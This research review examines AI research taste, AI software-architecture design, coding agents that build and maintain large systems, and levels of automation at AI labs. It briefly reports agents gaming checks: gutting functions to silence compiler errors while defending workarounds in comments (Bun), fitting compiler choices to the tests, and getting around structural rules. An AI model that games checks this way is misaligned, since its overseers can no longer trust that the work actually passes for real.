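The proposals resembled human papers much more often in their problems and motivations than in their concrete approaches. This is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's account, in which Claude can find the method once people have chosen the goal. Some of the difference may come from the measure, since two papers can share a broad problem much more easily than a detailed plan. The agents also wrote their proposals without running experiments that could have shown an approach was failing. Still, the result fits the Stanford finding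 that AI proposals look better on paper than they turn out to be.

An AI proposal that doesn't match later papers might still be a good direction that everybody else has missed. Zhong and colleagues therefore had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the AI proposals lower than the papers, particularly on their chances of success, and gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper. This makes it less likely that the agents were ahead of their field, though the ratings are again opinions about untried ideas.

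Another weakness of the measure is that it can score an older model above a newer one, even when the older model is unlikely to have better taste. Among proposals on machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, matched up to 6.0% of the weighted points in human papers, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, matched at most 2.3%. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in another test of this kind, where the older Qwen2.5 models beat both GPT-4.1 and the newer Qwen3.5. Qwen2.5's forecasts were broader, which may have helped them match more papers, but Li and colleagues could not determine how much this contributed.

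### Whether training can produce taste

Anthropic suggests that models may yet acquire taste, because they have become good at other skills they once lacked, such as explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. But it also describes a possible future in which more data and computing cannot produce a great researcher's judgement, and progress has to wait for a new kind of model. It considers that future unlikely, arguing that every ability it can measure has kept improving.

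Attempts to train taste directly have had some success. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict which of two ideas had scored higher in public rankings of AI methods. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. A model called *MLE-World* (2026) predicts what a machine-learning program will produce when it runs, using far less computing than a large general model. An agent can use such predictions to discard weak candidates before running them.

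These systems learn from experimental scores, which don't measure whether the question was worth asking. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to account for importance by using citations as a measure of it. They built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, and it was just as accurate on papers published in 2025, after its training examples ended. They then used a model trained in this way to reward another for proposing ideas likely to have a high impact.

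Citations, however, measure attention. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the model correctly predicts, partly from the topic, that a paper on a general training method will collect more citations than one on preparing data. A model that learns to recognise popular subjects may steer researchers towards work that many others are already doing. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% on the same test without the special training, while the most capable models in TASTE did no better than chance. Predicting citations is evidently a different skill from agreeing with experienced researchers about what to do next.

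The optimistic view is most convincing for decisions with quick results. Every experiment an agent runs adds an example of a choice and its outcome, and Jaffe and Sherburn think AI companies may not have started training for this skill directly. Choosing problems produces far fewer examples. A team may make that choice four times a year, learn whether it was a good one much later, and never see what the rejected projects would have produced. A company could instead train on the preferences of its best researchers, but given the level of agreement in TASTE, it would first have to decide whose preferences to copy.

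## Designing a system's architecture

The design of a large software system, like the choice of a research problem, can take years to prove right or wrong. The system's architecture is the part of the design that is hard to change later. It includes where a company stores its customers' balances, because every program that reads or changes a balance depends on that choice, whereas it excludes the colour of a button, which a developer can change in a minute.

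Architects compare designs by their quality attributes, which are properties of the whole system such as speed, security or ease of change. Improving one attribute often makes another worse. *Assistants, Not Architects* (Sahu, Bothra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of encrypting all traffic between the parts of a system. Encryption makes the system more secure but uses processing power, so the architect may need special hardware to keep the system fast.

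### How an architect works: a payment service

Suppose an online marketplace needs a payment service that charges cards, keeps customers' balances, checks for fraud and produces figures for the finance team. In one design, all four parts read and write a single shared database. In another, each part is a separate service with its own data, and the services communicate through an event log, a permanent list of events such as "customer 12 paid €80". Each service adds its own events to the end of the list and reads the others' events when it is ready.

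The architect starts by gathering requirements. In its written brief, the company asks for a system that can handle up to 50 payments per second, answer within half a second, and keep seven years of records. Both designs can meet these requirements, but the facts that would favour one of them are not in the brief or any other document.

| Fact | Who knows it | Design it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Finance staff correct wrong payments every evening by searching the old database directly | The finance staff, who consider it too ordinary to mention | Shared database |
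| One of the two engineers who can run an event log plans to leave in spring | The engineer and a close colleague | Shared database |
| The managing director would rather lose sales than let customers overspend | Nobody, until someone asks her | Shared database |
| The fraud team is unhappy with its supplier and wants to replace it | The head of the fraud team | Event log |
| The company may open in a second country next year | Two directors, who are keeping it secret | Event log |

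An AI system could read every file in the company without finding any of this. Most of these facts are easy to get by asking, but somebody has to think of the question and know whom to ask. The managing director may not have an opinion about overspending until the architect explains that she has to choose.

Next, the architect ranks the quality attributes. Correct balances come first, based on the managing director's answer. Ease of operation comes second, because soon only one engineer will be able to run an event log, and ease of change comes third. Sahu and colleagues built a design tool, Kepler, that treats such a ranking as a strict order, because numerical weights would have no consistent meaning in practice. A lower priority matters only when designs tie on the higher ones, though the architect can set minimum levels, such as the half-second limit.

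The architect then compares how the two structures behave in specific situations. Suppose a customer with a balance of €100 makes two purchases of €80 at almost the same moment. The shared database locks the balance while it subtracts the first €80, then rejects the second purchase because only €20 is left. With the event log, the service that accepts payments may check its own copy of the balances, which could be a fraction of a second out of date. It might then approve both purchases, leaving the customer €60 in debt. The architect can prevent this by making a single service approve every payment, but payments then depend on that service as heavily as they would on a shared database.

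The event log handles failures better. A faulty fraud check can overload a shared database and stop all payments. With the log, payments continue while the fraud service is down. If it is down for ten minutes at 50 payments per second, 30,000 payments will be waiting in the log when it restarts. A service that can check 150 payments per second clears the backlog in five minutes, since 50 new ones arrive every second. But by then the company may have shipped goods for payments the service hadn't yet checked.

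The shared database is the best choice under the company's ranking. If the directors had put ease of change first, the event log would probably have been the better choice, because it lets a team replace its own service without touching anyone else's data.

Finally, the architect writes an architecture decision record, a short document that explains what the team decided and why.

| Part of the record | Entry |
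|---|---|
| Context | Balances must always be correct. From spring, only one engineer will be able to run an event log. |
| Decision | Use one shared database. Only one part of the code may change balances. |
| Rejected alternative | Separate services joined by an event log, because two purchases could spend the same money. |
| Consequences | An overloaded database stops all payments. Teams must agree on changes to shared tables. |
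| When to reconsider | If the company opens in a second country or exceeds 500 payments per second. |

Without a record of the decision, a developer or AI agent who later reads the code will find a shared database but can't tell whether the team rejected an event log or never considered one. Good records would give AI some of this missing context, but architecture documents go out of date. *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 15,000 architecture diagrams in which roughly 75% had never changed after they were first drawn.

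### From written requirements to a diagram

Li and colleagues also created R2ABench, a test of whether AI can turn written requirements into a diagram of a system's components and the connections between them. It covers 68 software projects, 17 from graduate courses and 51 from the code-sharing site GitHub. The AI writes its diagram in a text notation that a program can draw and check. The researchers then compare it with a reference diagram from the project. The reference diagrams have about 16 components and 12 connections on average.

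Li and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder, each on its own and in three kinds of agent software. Depending on the combination, the diagrams included between 67% and 85% of the reference components. The connections were much worse, as measured by F1, which combines precision (the share of the AI's connections that match the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's connections that the AI included). A perfect match scores 1, and no combination scored above 0.18.

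The average usable diagram had 27 or 28 connections that were not in the reference and lacked nine or ten that were. A diagram with 30 connections, three of them among the reference's 12, would have a precision of 10%, a recall of 25% and an F1 of about 0.14.

A connection can differ from the reference and still be reasonable. If the shared-database design were the reference for the payment service, a good event-log design would match almost none of its connections, because every part would connect to the log instead of the database. Li and colleagues accept that the same requirements can lead to several reasonable architectures. But they did not have any architects do the task, so it is unclear what score a competent person would get, and it might be far below 1.

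The results on coverage are harder to dismiss. An AI judge estimated that the diagrams reflected 67% to 70% of all requirements, but only 49% to 58% of the architecturally significant ones, which should influence the structure most. In one example from the paper, which resembles the payment service, the requirements specify reliable calls to an outside payment company. A good diagram would include mechanisms for this, such as a time limit and a second attempt. A poor one has only a vague label about reliability, and may add Kafka, a popular event log, even though nothing in the requirements supports it.

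### A 43% failure rate, and what it counts

Sahu and colleagues report that language models have a "43% failure rate" when describing the software that runs cloud services. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to list, with references, what 11 software components do and what they need to work, then compared each statement with a human expert's list. The figure doesn't measure how often AI-designed systems fail.

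The model made 45 statements. Eleven matched the expert's list, 14 were correct points that the expert had left out, and 20 were wrong. The model also missed 22 points on the expert's list. Sahu and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the 43%, but it is close to the share of wrong statements (20 out of 45, or 44%). The sample is small, and the 14 correct additions show that the expert's list was incomplete too.

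Some of the errors would have ruled out a good design. Gemini found an obscure conflict between particular versions of Linkerd and Docker, and claimed that the two components could not work together. But it made no errors on five pieces of hardware. Sahu and colleagues say the difference arises because information about software is scattered across blogs and forums, and may be incomplete, contradictory or out of date.

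The researchers also tested complete designs on a hotel booking application with 18 small services. They asked ChatGPT to choose the supporting software, prioritising easy setup first and speed second. It largely copied the recommendations in the application's documentation, even where these did not suit the priorities. For example, it proposed running some services on one platform and the rest on another, which makes setup harder. It also chose Docker to run the programs, although the platform it had selected no longer supports Docker directly. Gemini's designs were not significantly different.

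When the researchers made speed the first priority, ChatGPT switched to a faster way of managing traffic between services. Its new design still used Docker, an outdated choice, but otherwise matched Kepler's.

Sahu and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a tool they had built and filled with experts' knowledge. ChatGPT had to answer in one attempt, without trying anything out. The researchers acknowledge that further prompting can improve its designs, but point out that the architect then has to recognise what is wrong with them.

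### Designing hardware with and without a simulator

Computer hardware also has an architecture, and simulators can measure how well a design performs before anyone builds it. *ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 20 hardware design tasks, such as writing the rule that determines what a processor removes from its cache, a small, fast memory. It scored each agent's design against a baseline, where 1 means equal performance and 1.2 means 20% better.

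The simulator checks designs automatically, and the researchers varied how much of it the agents could use. In the easiest setting, agents had a ready-made testing setup and could revise their designs after each measurement. In the second, they got the simulator's code but had to set up their own experiments. In the hardest, they had only information about the workload and the design limits, and had to commit to a design without measurements. The table gives each agent's average score, excluding invalid designs.

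| Model | Ready-made testing | Simulator code | No simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.74 | 1.88 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.68 | 1.90 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.75 | 1.32 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

In one task with ready-made testing, GPT-5.5 had to speed up the exchange of data between eight processors connected in a ring. The starting design took 15,775 clock cycles. GPT-5.5 first tried a method with fewer steps, but this took 64,772 cycles because the data had to travel long distances around the ring. It then returned to the original method and split the data into smaller pieces that could travel at the same time, which reduced the total to 10,188 cycles. An engineer might well have worked the same way.

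Without the simulator, the agents were bad at judging their own designs. Of 80 final designs, 56 ran and respected all the limits, but 31 of those were worse than the baseline. The agents had predicted an improvement for 19 of those 31. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that one of its designs would be slightly faster than the baseline, but it was about 42 times slower.

GPT-5.5 still beat the baseline on 65% of tasks without a simulator, while the other three models managed 25% to 35%. Those three are smaller or cheaper, so their results may not reflect what the best AI available can do. GPT-5.5 also used different agent software from the others, and each agent attempted each task only once per setting. But even GPT-5.5 was poor at predicting performance. When it wrote programs to rank its own candidate designs, the programs' rankings agreed only weakly with the simulator's.

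The agents rarely invented anything. Six of the tasks involved writing code for a hardware mechanism. An AI judge found only one new mechanism among the 72 submissions, and that mechanism performed 9% worse than the standard method.

### Teams of agents and AI judges

In *Collaborative LLM Agents for C4 Software Architecture Design Automation*, Szczepanik and Chudziak (2025) tried to improve AI designs by having language models imitate a team of specialists, such as a software architect, a lead developer and a security specialist. These agents discussed a system for one or three rounds, and other agents then turned the discussion into a report and diagrams. The diagrams covered the first three levels of C4, a method of drawing a system at four levels of detail, from its users and surroundings down to its code.

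On five short briefs, including one for a library system, the team mostly did worse than a single agent. With GPT-4o, an AI judge gave the single agent 4.8 out of 5 for clarity and the three-round team 3.2. The single agent's diagrams captured 52% of the brief's main elements, compared with 34% for the team's. The team's designs had slightly more components and fewer syntax errors, but took about 500,000 tokens, compared with 40,000 for the single agent. The team's members often gave the same component different names, a problem Szczepanik and Chudziak think a shared glossary might reduce. All the models they tested are now old, so newer ones might work together better.

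*Bridging Requirements and Architecture* (2026), by a different Li and Zhang and their colleagues, describes a more elaborate system called MAAD. One agent analyses the requirements, a second draws diagrams, a third writes the documentation, and a fourth looks for problems and sends the work back. The second and third agents can also look up passages in architecture standards and textbooks. On ten requirements documents, MAAD produced more complete and modular designs than MetaGPT, a general system of software agents. The researchers report that six architects who reviewed the results gave favourable feedback, but the architects did not produce competing designs.

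One measure in that study is the average number of dependencies per module, where fewer is usually better. In a simple drawing of the payment service, the shared-database design has five modules, four of which depend on the fifth, the database. The event-log design also has five, four of which depend on the log. Both designs average 0.8 dependencies per module, even though only one of them might let a customer spend the same money twice.

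An AI judge could detect the overspending problem, because it reads what the components do. It can also easily check whether hundreds of diagrams are clear and include what the brief requires. But it can't show that a design would work, and if it has only the brief, it too will lack information about the engineer who is leaving. It may therefore approve an event log for the same reasons another model proposed one.

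Szczepanik and Chudziak did not compare their judge with human experts. R2ABench did, and its judge scored within one point of the human reviewers' consensus 73% of the time on a five-point scale. This is a lenient test, because a judge that gave every diagram a 3 would be within one point of every human score from 2 to 4. The reviewers were software developers with about four years of experience, so their agreement with the judge would not prove that a senior architect would agree with it.

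### Why AI designs fail, and what would help

A bad design may come from missing context, wrong facts about components, or weak reasoning about trade-offs. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the studies provide some evidence about all three causes.

Missing context explains part of the poor result on R2ABench. Li and colleagues examined 233 of the connections that AI systems had missed and found that 28% could not be worked out from the requirements, while the other 72% were at least partly implied. Even when the researchers counted only the connections that followed directly from the requirements, the overall F1 was about 0.11. Most of the failure therefore has other causes. One could be that several designs are reasonable.

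Missing context is probably a bigger problem in real projects. The R2ABench requirements are more complete than those an architect usually has at the start. For the GitHub projects, a language model had reconstructed them partly from finished code, which already reflects many of the architect's decisions. In a new project, nobody has made those decisions yet, and a newer model could not deduce from the brief that an engineer plans to leave. Access to messages and meeting notes would help, as would an agent that interviews staff. R2ABench doesn't test interviewing, because the AI system can't ask questions. Even an excellent interviewer would need somebody with authority to decide how many sales the company should give up to prevent overspending.

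Factual errors about components should be the easiest problem to fix. An agent that isn't sure whether Linkerd works with Docker can install both and test them, if it has access to the right machines. Newer models may also make fewer of these errors, though they will still have to deal with contradictory sources.

Sahu and colleagues propose that experts check the facts once and store them in a form that a program can use. In their system, Kepler, experts record what each component needs and what it conflicts with. A solver, a program that searches for combinations satisfying a set of logical rules, then finds the best design under the architect's ranking. In one example, the highest-ranked method of spreading network traffic needed network cards with a large buffer, but another component needed cards with a special feature for fast data transfer, and no available card had both. Kepler therefore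 chose the next-best traffic method and could output the reason. People and language models can easily miss such conflicts when a design has dozens of components. However, entering all the facts and keeping them up to date is a lot of work for experts.

ArchEval provides the clearest evidence of weak reasoning, because its agents knew the goal, the workload and the limits but still chose many designs worse than the baseline. Stronger models will probably do better, judging by GPT-5.5's large lead over the other three. Simulators also help, since an agent that can test ten designs doesn't need to predict which is best. This works less well for software. A team can test in an afternoon how many payments per second a system can handle, but it may not find out how easy the system is to change until it has spent years changing it, and the same is true of code that agents add.

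ChatGPT's hotel design suggests that the causes can occur together. Its choice of Docker may have come from outdated information, while its mixture of two platforms looks more like a failure to apply the stated priorities. Better documentation would probably have corrected only the choice of Docker.

None of these five studies compares AI with practising architects on equal terms, so they can't establish that people are better at architecture. In *Assistants, Not Architects*, the researchers marked the model's answers against a human expert's list but didn't test the expert. R2ABench and ArchEval use existing or prepared designs as their standard. Human architects might also do worse than expected. Sahu and colleagues note that modern systems have more interactions than one person can keep in mind, and the MAAD researchers say that architects under time pressure often consider few alternatives.

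A fair test would give architects and AI systems the same client, the same tools and the same time to ask questions. Engineers who did not know the source of each design would then build the designs and spend a year or more adapting them to new requirements. Testing each design this way would probably cost far more than the Stanford group spent on each research idea.

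## Building and maintaining large systems with coding agents

Coding agents can now build a large program in days and keep adding to it, so the effects of a poor design may show up in weeks instead of years. Often that design emerges from thousands of small changes, made by agents that each have one task to finish, without anyone having chosen it.

### How structure decays

Suppose agents maintain the payment service, where only one part of the code is allowed to change customers' balances. The company asks an agent to add refunds. The quickest way is to write new code that adds money directly to the balance, so the agent does that, and every test passes. Another agent, working on vouchers, copies and adapts the refund code. Three places in the program now change balances. When the company introduces a second currency, somebody has to find and change all three, and if they miss the voucher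 code, a customer with a $10 voucher gets €10.

Each agent completed its task, but a boundary in the design has disappeared, the same logic exists in several places, and the next change will take more work than it would have a month earlier. The tests didn't catch these problems because they check the program's behavior, not its structure.

Human teams damage their software in the same way and call the result technical debt. Agents may build up this debt faster because they make more changes per day. Many also start each task with no memory of earlier ones, so people have to write down any rules where the agents will find them.

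### Agents that extend their own code

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a complete specification and check the result once, so they can't detect this kind of decay. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents over three to eight rounds. The agent writes a program from the first specification, then extends it as each later specification adds requirements. It keeps its code between rounds but not the conversation. The specifications describe only how the program should behave, so the agent has to decide how to organise the code, and it never sees the tests.

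One of the 36 problems asks for a tool that searches source code. At first, the tool only has to find matching text in Python files. Later rounds add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program in the first round will have a lot to rewrite.

Orlanski and colleagues measure decay in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. A function is a named block of code that does one job, and its cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through it. To calculate erosion, they weight each function by its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its length in lines.

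A program might have ten small functions, each with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines, and one big function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines. The small ones weigh 3 × 4 = 12 each, or 120 together, and the big one weighs 20 × 10 = 200. Erosion is 200 out of 320, or 63%. If an agent adds a new feature to the big function, raising its complexity to 26 and its length to 144 lines, erosion rises to 72%. If it writes two new small functions instead, erosion falls to 58%.

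None of the 15 models passed every test in every round of even one problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests in 14.8% of rounds. This is a harsh measure, because each round repeats the earlier tests and one early mistake can cause failures in every later round. In 28.1% of rounds, GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests, and in 66.8% it passed all the tests of features the specification explicitly mentioned.

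Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one project, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 to 240 lines, partly because the agent repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of creating a shared helper. The average round cost 2.2 times as much at the end of a project as at the start. Some of that increase would have happened even in a well-organised program, because a larger program takes longer to read. Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, another benchmark in which agents build on their own code, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

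For a human comparison, the researchers applied the same measures to 473 public Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks.

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Human projects, average | 19% | 34% |
| All agents, average | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5, told only to solve the problem | 32% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, also told to avoid bloated code | 21% | 21% |

The agents' code also decayed faster. Its erosion grew by 2.6 percentage points per round, compared with a median of 0.5 points between sampled versions of a human project. This comparison is rough, because a round adds a substantial feature to a small new program, while a human project may be years old and barely change between two versions. The human programmers were also working on different tasks, and some of their recent code probably came from AI. The verbosity measure counts wasteful patterns that were partly based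 on habits seen in AI code, which makes the agents look worse. That bias doesn't explain the growth in verbosity, though, because nearly all the growth came from duplicated code.

With one extra instruction, GPT-5.5's erosion fell below the human average and its verbosity came close to it, as the last row of the table shows. This weakens the claim that agents inevitably write worse-structured code than people. But the instruction also reduced the share of rounds in which GPT-5.5 passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%. It mostly improved the code's initial quality, which still declined over later rounds. Only GPT-5.4 finished with tidier code than it began with.

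Newer models have since overtaken all of these and may do better, though not necessarily. Average erosion fell from 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT-5.5, but rose from 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% for Opus 4.7.

### Three large builds

The benchmark programs are small, but three public projects from 2026 are closer in size to commercial software. They differ in how much of the architecture already existed. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how agents translated an existing program into another programming language. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how agents wrote a standard kind of program from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes FastRender, a web browser from Cursor, a company that makes coding tools.

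| | Bun | C compiler | FastRender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 11 days | 2 weeks | About a week |
| Size | 535,496 lines, translated | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines |
| Model cost at list prices | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 | Several million dollars (outside estimate) |
| Main source of the architecture | The existing program | Established compiler design | Agents, guided by web standards |
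| Human role | One engineer planned and monitored the work | One researcher outlined the goal and built the tests | One engineer set the goal and did not steer the runs |
| Result | In production use | Works on many programs, but not a replacement for a standard compiler | Displays some real websites; experimental |

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, where programmers release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so were causing crashes and memory leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner wanted the Rust version to keep the old architecture, so that his team could still navigate the code, and to look as though a program had converted it line by line.

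He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated all 1,448. Two other copies reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days. Most of the remaining time went into making the code compile and pass Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks.

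When something went wrong, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code. At one point, the agents emptied the functions that caused compiler errors and added long comments to defend other workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Sumner did make one large structural change. The Zig program was a single unit, and he wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 parts that compile separately. Some parts depended on each other in a circle, which Rust does not allow. Agents worked out where the code should go and moved it, which exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. Sumner calls these circular dependencies the trickiest class of error in the project. Agents resolved them, but Sumner had decided to split the program and what the split was for.

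The new version passed the whole test suite, and Sumner lists 19 known regressions (features that used to work but broke), all since fixed. He is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a model it had not yet released. His estimate that three engineers would have needed a year is a guess. However, Willison confirmed in July 2026 that the Rust version was already running inside Anthropic's coding agent on a very large number of computers, where serious faults would be hard to hide.

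A compiler turns source code into instructions that a processor can run. The agents that wrote Carlini's compiler had no internet access, so they couldn't copy an existing one, but their model had learned from the public code of several. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created LLVM, one of the two best-known compiler projects, recognised much of its design in the agents' compiler. He compares their compiler to the early work of a strong undergraduate team and found nothing new in it. Some choices seemed to serve the tests instead of solving the general problem, so he doubts the compiler will cope well with programs unlike those in the tests.

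Carlini specified a few features of the design, but he put most of his effort into tests and feedback. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini divided the problem by compiling most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve those files, so the agents could work in parallel again, each looking for a different bug.

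The finished compiler passes 99% of most standard test suites and can build a working version of Linux. But the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes frequently broke existing features. Carlini thinks the project had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6.

FastRender's agents had the most freedom. The project gave them the web standards, which specify in great detail what a browser must do but leave its internal structure largely open. When all agents had equal status in early versions, they avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then divided them into planners, which split up the work, and workers, which carried it out. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak.

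The agents made design decisions that an architect would normally want to discuss. They switched off JavaScript, which most modern websites need, while they were still building the part that runs it. One agent added somebody else's JavaScript engine as a stopgap because other agents hadn't finished theirs. Agents also adopted an outside library for arranging items on a page, though the aim was to build a browser from scratch. Lin blames his instructions for this, because he never specified which parts the agents should write themselves.

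Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates FastRender's code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees, and 2.1 for architecture. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a four-star system. It sells the tool that produced these scores, so it has an interest in finding problems, though it applies the same tool to human code. It also points out that FastRender was an experiment that Cursor never presented as a finished product.

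The three results fit the idea that agents do best when somebody else has designed the system. But the projects also used different models, and the most successful project was the latest and had the strongest model. Nobody has published a comparable maintainability score for the other two. Even FastRender's agents did not design it entirely themselves. A blogger quoted by Software Improvement Group found that their planning documents used existing browsers as guides.

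A smaller browser suggests that close supervision may matter as much as an inherited design. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a programmer who, annoyed by the publicity around FastRender, steered a single agent for three days. The resulting browser could display web pages with 20,000 lines of code, while FastRender had about 1.6 million by Willison's count. The comparison shows that line count is a poor measure of what agents have achieved, but it doesn't prove that 99% of Cursor's code was unnecessary, because the two browsers may not have the same features.

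### Anthropic's view of its own code

Anthropic has far more experience with coding agents than these projects provide. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company added to its own software. Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. It says many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than human code on the second criterion in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. It expects Claude's code to be better within a year.

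This is weak evidence. Anthropic doesn't say how many people it asked or what code they compared, and it gives no sign that the comparison was blind. It admits that its staff don't fully agree, yet states equality as fact in a highlighted passage of the same article. The company also sells Claude, and its engineers have strong reasons to think well of a tool they use all day.

Even if the staff are right, the system as a whole can get harder to modify while each change, read on its own, looks as good as a colleague's. The SlopCodeBench results don't contradict Anthropic's claim either, because the agents there started with an empty folder and a bare instruction to solve the problem, whereas Claude at Anthropic works under engineers' direction in software whose structure people built over several years. A stronger test would compare how much work later changes take in parts of Anthropic's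 software written mostly by Claude and in parts written mostly by people.

### Whether design matters if only agents read the code

Readable code may matter less if people stop reading it. An essay from the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) describes a conference attended by some engineers who still checked agents' work line by line and others who ignored the code as long as it passed automatic checks.

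The engineers who ignore the code can point out that most programmers never look at the instructions their compiler produces. People could maintain a written specification instead of code, and have agents replace the code whenever necessary. Duplicated logic is a nuisance for a person who has to remember every copy, but an agent can search a million lines in seconds. Lin reports that new agents could still understand FastRender and make progress on it despite its size. Measures such as erosion come from research on human programmers, so a bad score doesn't prove that agents will struggle. If models keep improving, next year's may easily handle code that today's models handle badly.

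The Thoughtworks programmer, who admits to a conflict of interest, replies that models learned from code that people had organised for one another, so clear names and boundaries help agents too. In his experience, agents make more wrong assumptions in tangled code and have to read more of it, so technical debt increases a company's token use. He also finds that agents get around automatic rules meant to protect the code's structure. Carlini's trouble with new features that broke old ones is consistent with the view that good structure helps agents, but neither man compared agents' work on tidy and tangled versions of the same program. Such a comparison would be fairly cheap, and without it nobody can say how much bad design hinders agents.

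The analogy with compilers is the weakest part of the case for ignoring code. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of a program, but a specification in ordinary language leaves many decisions open, and two agents may fill the gaps differently. Bun's regressions show how much behaviour exists only in code. The old version ignored a stray byte at the end of a certain kind of text, while the new one crashed. The agents missed this even though they had the complete original and a huge set of tests. Agents that regenerated a program from its specification alone would probably change much more. Software Improvement Group adds that every new version would need its own security review, and that regenerating FastRender weekly would cost millions of dollars each time.

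Some of this disagreement arises because "design" covers both readability and the division of a system into parts. Comments and a consistent style may well matter less once agents do most of the reading. Boundaries between parts should matter for longer, because a model, like a person, can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and agents working in parallel need separate areas. Lin told Willison that FastRender's agents rarely made conflicting changes because the planners divided the work well, and that this division was also visible in the code.

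Readable code also matters because an engineer may have to take over when agents get stuck. Carlini's agents could not write one component that Linux needs to start on common PC processors, because their version took up over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Their compiler uses GCC for that job instead. If a company's agents got stuck and it had no such fallback, an engineer would first have to understand 100,000 lines of code that perhaps nobody had ever read.

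## Who directs the work at AI laboratories

In the large software builds, one person usually set the goal and agents did almost everything else. AI companies now do a growing part of their own research this way, and two have published figures on it. The figures help show which work people keep for themselves when agents are plentiful, though most come from companies measuring their own work.

### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

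Measuring how much AI research is done by AI requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists usually study automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks down about 1,000 US jobs into tasks. But its tasks for computer scientists are so broad that the first one, solving problems that involve hardware and software, covers almost everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six phases. The table follows OpenAI's summary of the phases.

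| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and technical specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and testing models, operating hardware, serving users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, products in use, other people's work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress and decisions |

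The claim that people still lead mostly concerns the first two phases. Epoch AI split a task in two when AI seemed likely to take over the parts at very different times. It took particular care with tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about them.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it, and Anthropic uses the same scale under the names AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI contributes nothing. At AL1, it is occasionally useful for looking something up, and at AL2 it speeds up parts of the task while a person reviews everything. AL3 to AL5 differ mainly in how much a person still decides.

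| Level | Watching a training run | Deciding whether to scale up a training method |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | An engineer notices rising errors and tells the agent what to check. The agent finds bad data, and the engineer decides how to restart the run. | A researcher chooses the comparisons that matter. The agent runs them, and the researcher draws the conclusion. |
| AL4, "leads" | An engineer asks the agent to keep the run healthy. The agent finds and removes the bad data, restarts the run, and reports to the engineer. | A researcher asks whether the method deserves a bigger run. The agent plans the comparisons, interprets them and recommends an answer, which the researcher accepts or rejects. |
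| AL5, "autonomous" | The agent looks after the run from start to finish, and nobody supervises it. | The agent notices a promising method, tests it and starts the bigger run without asking anyone. |

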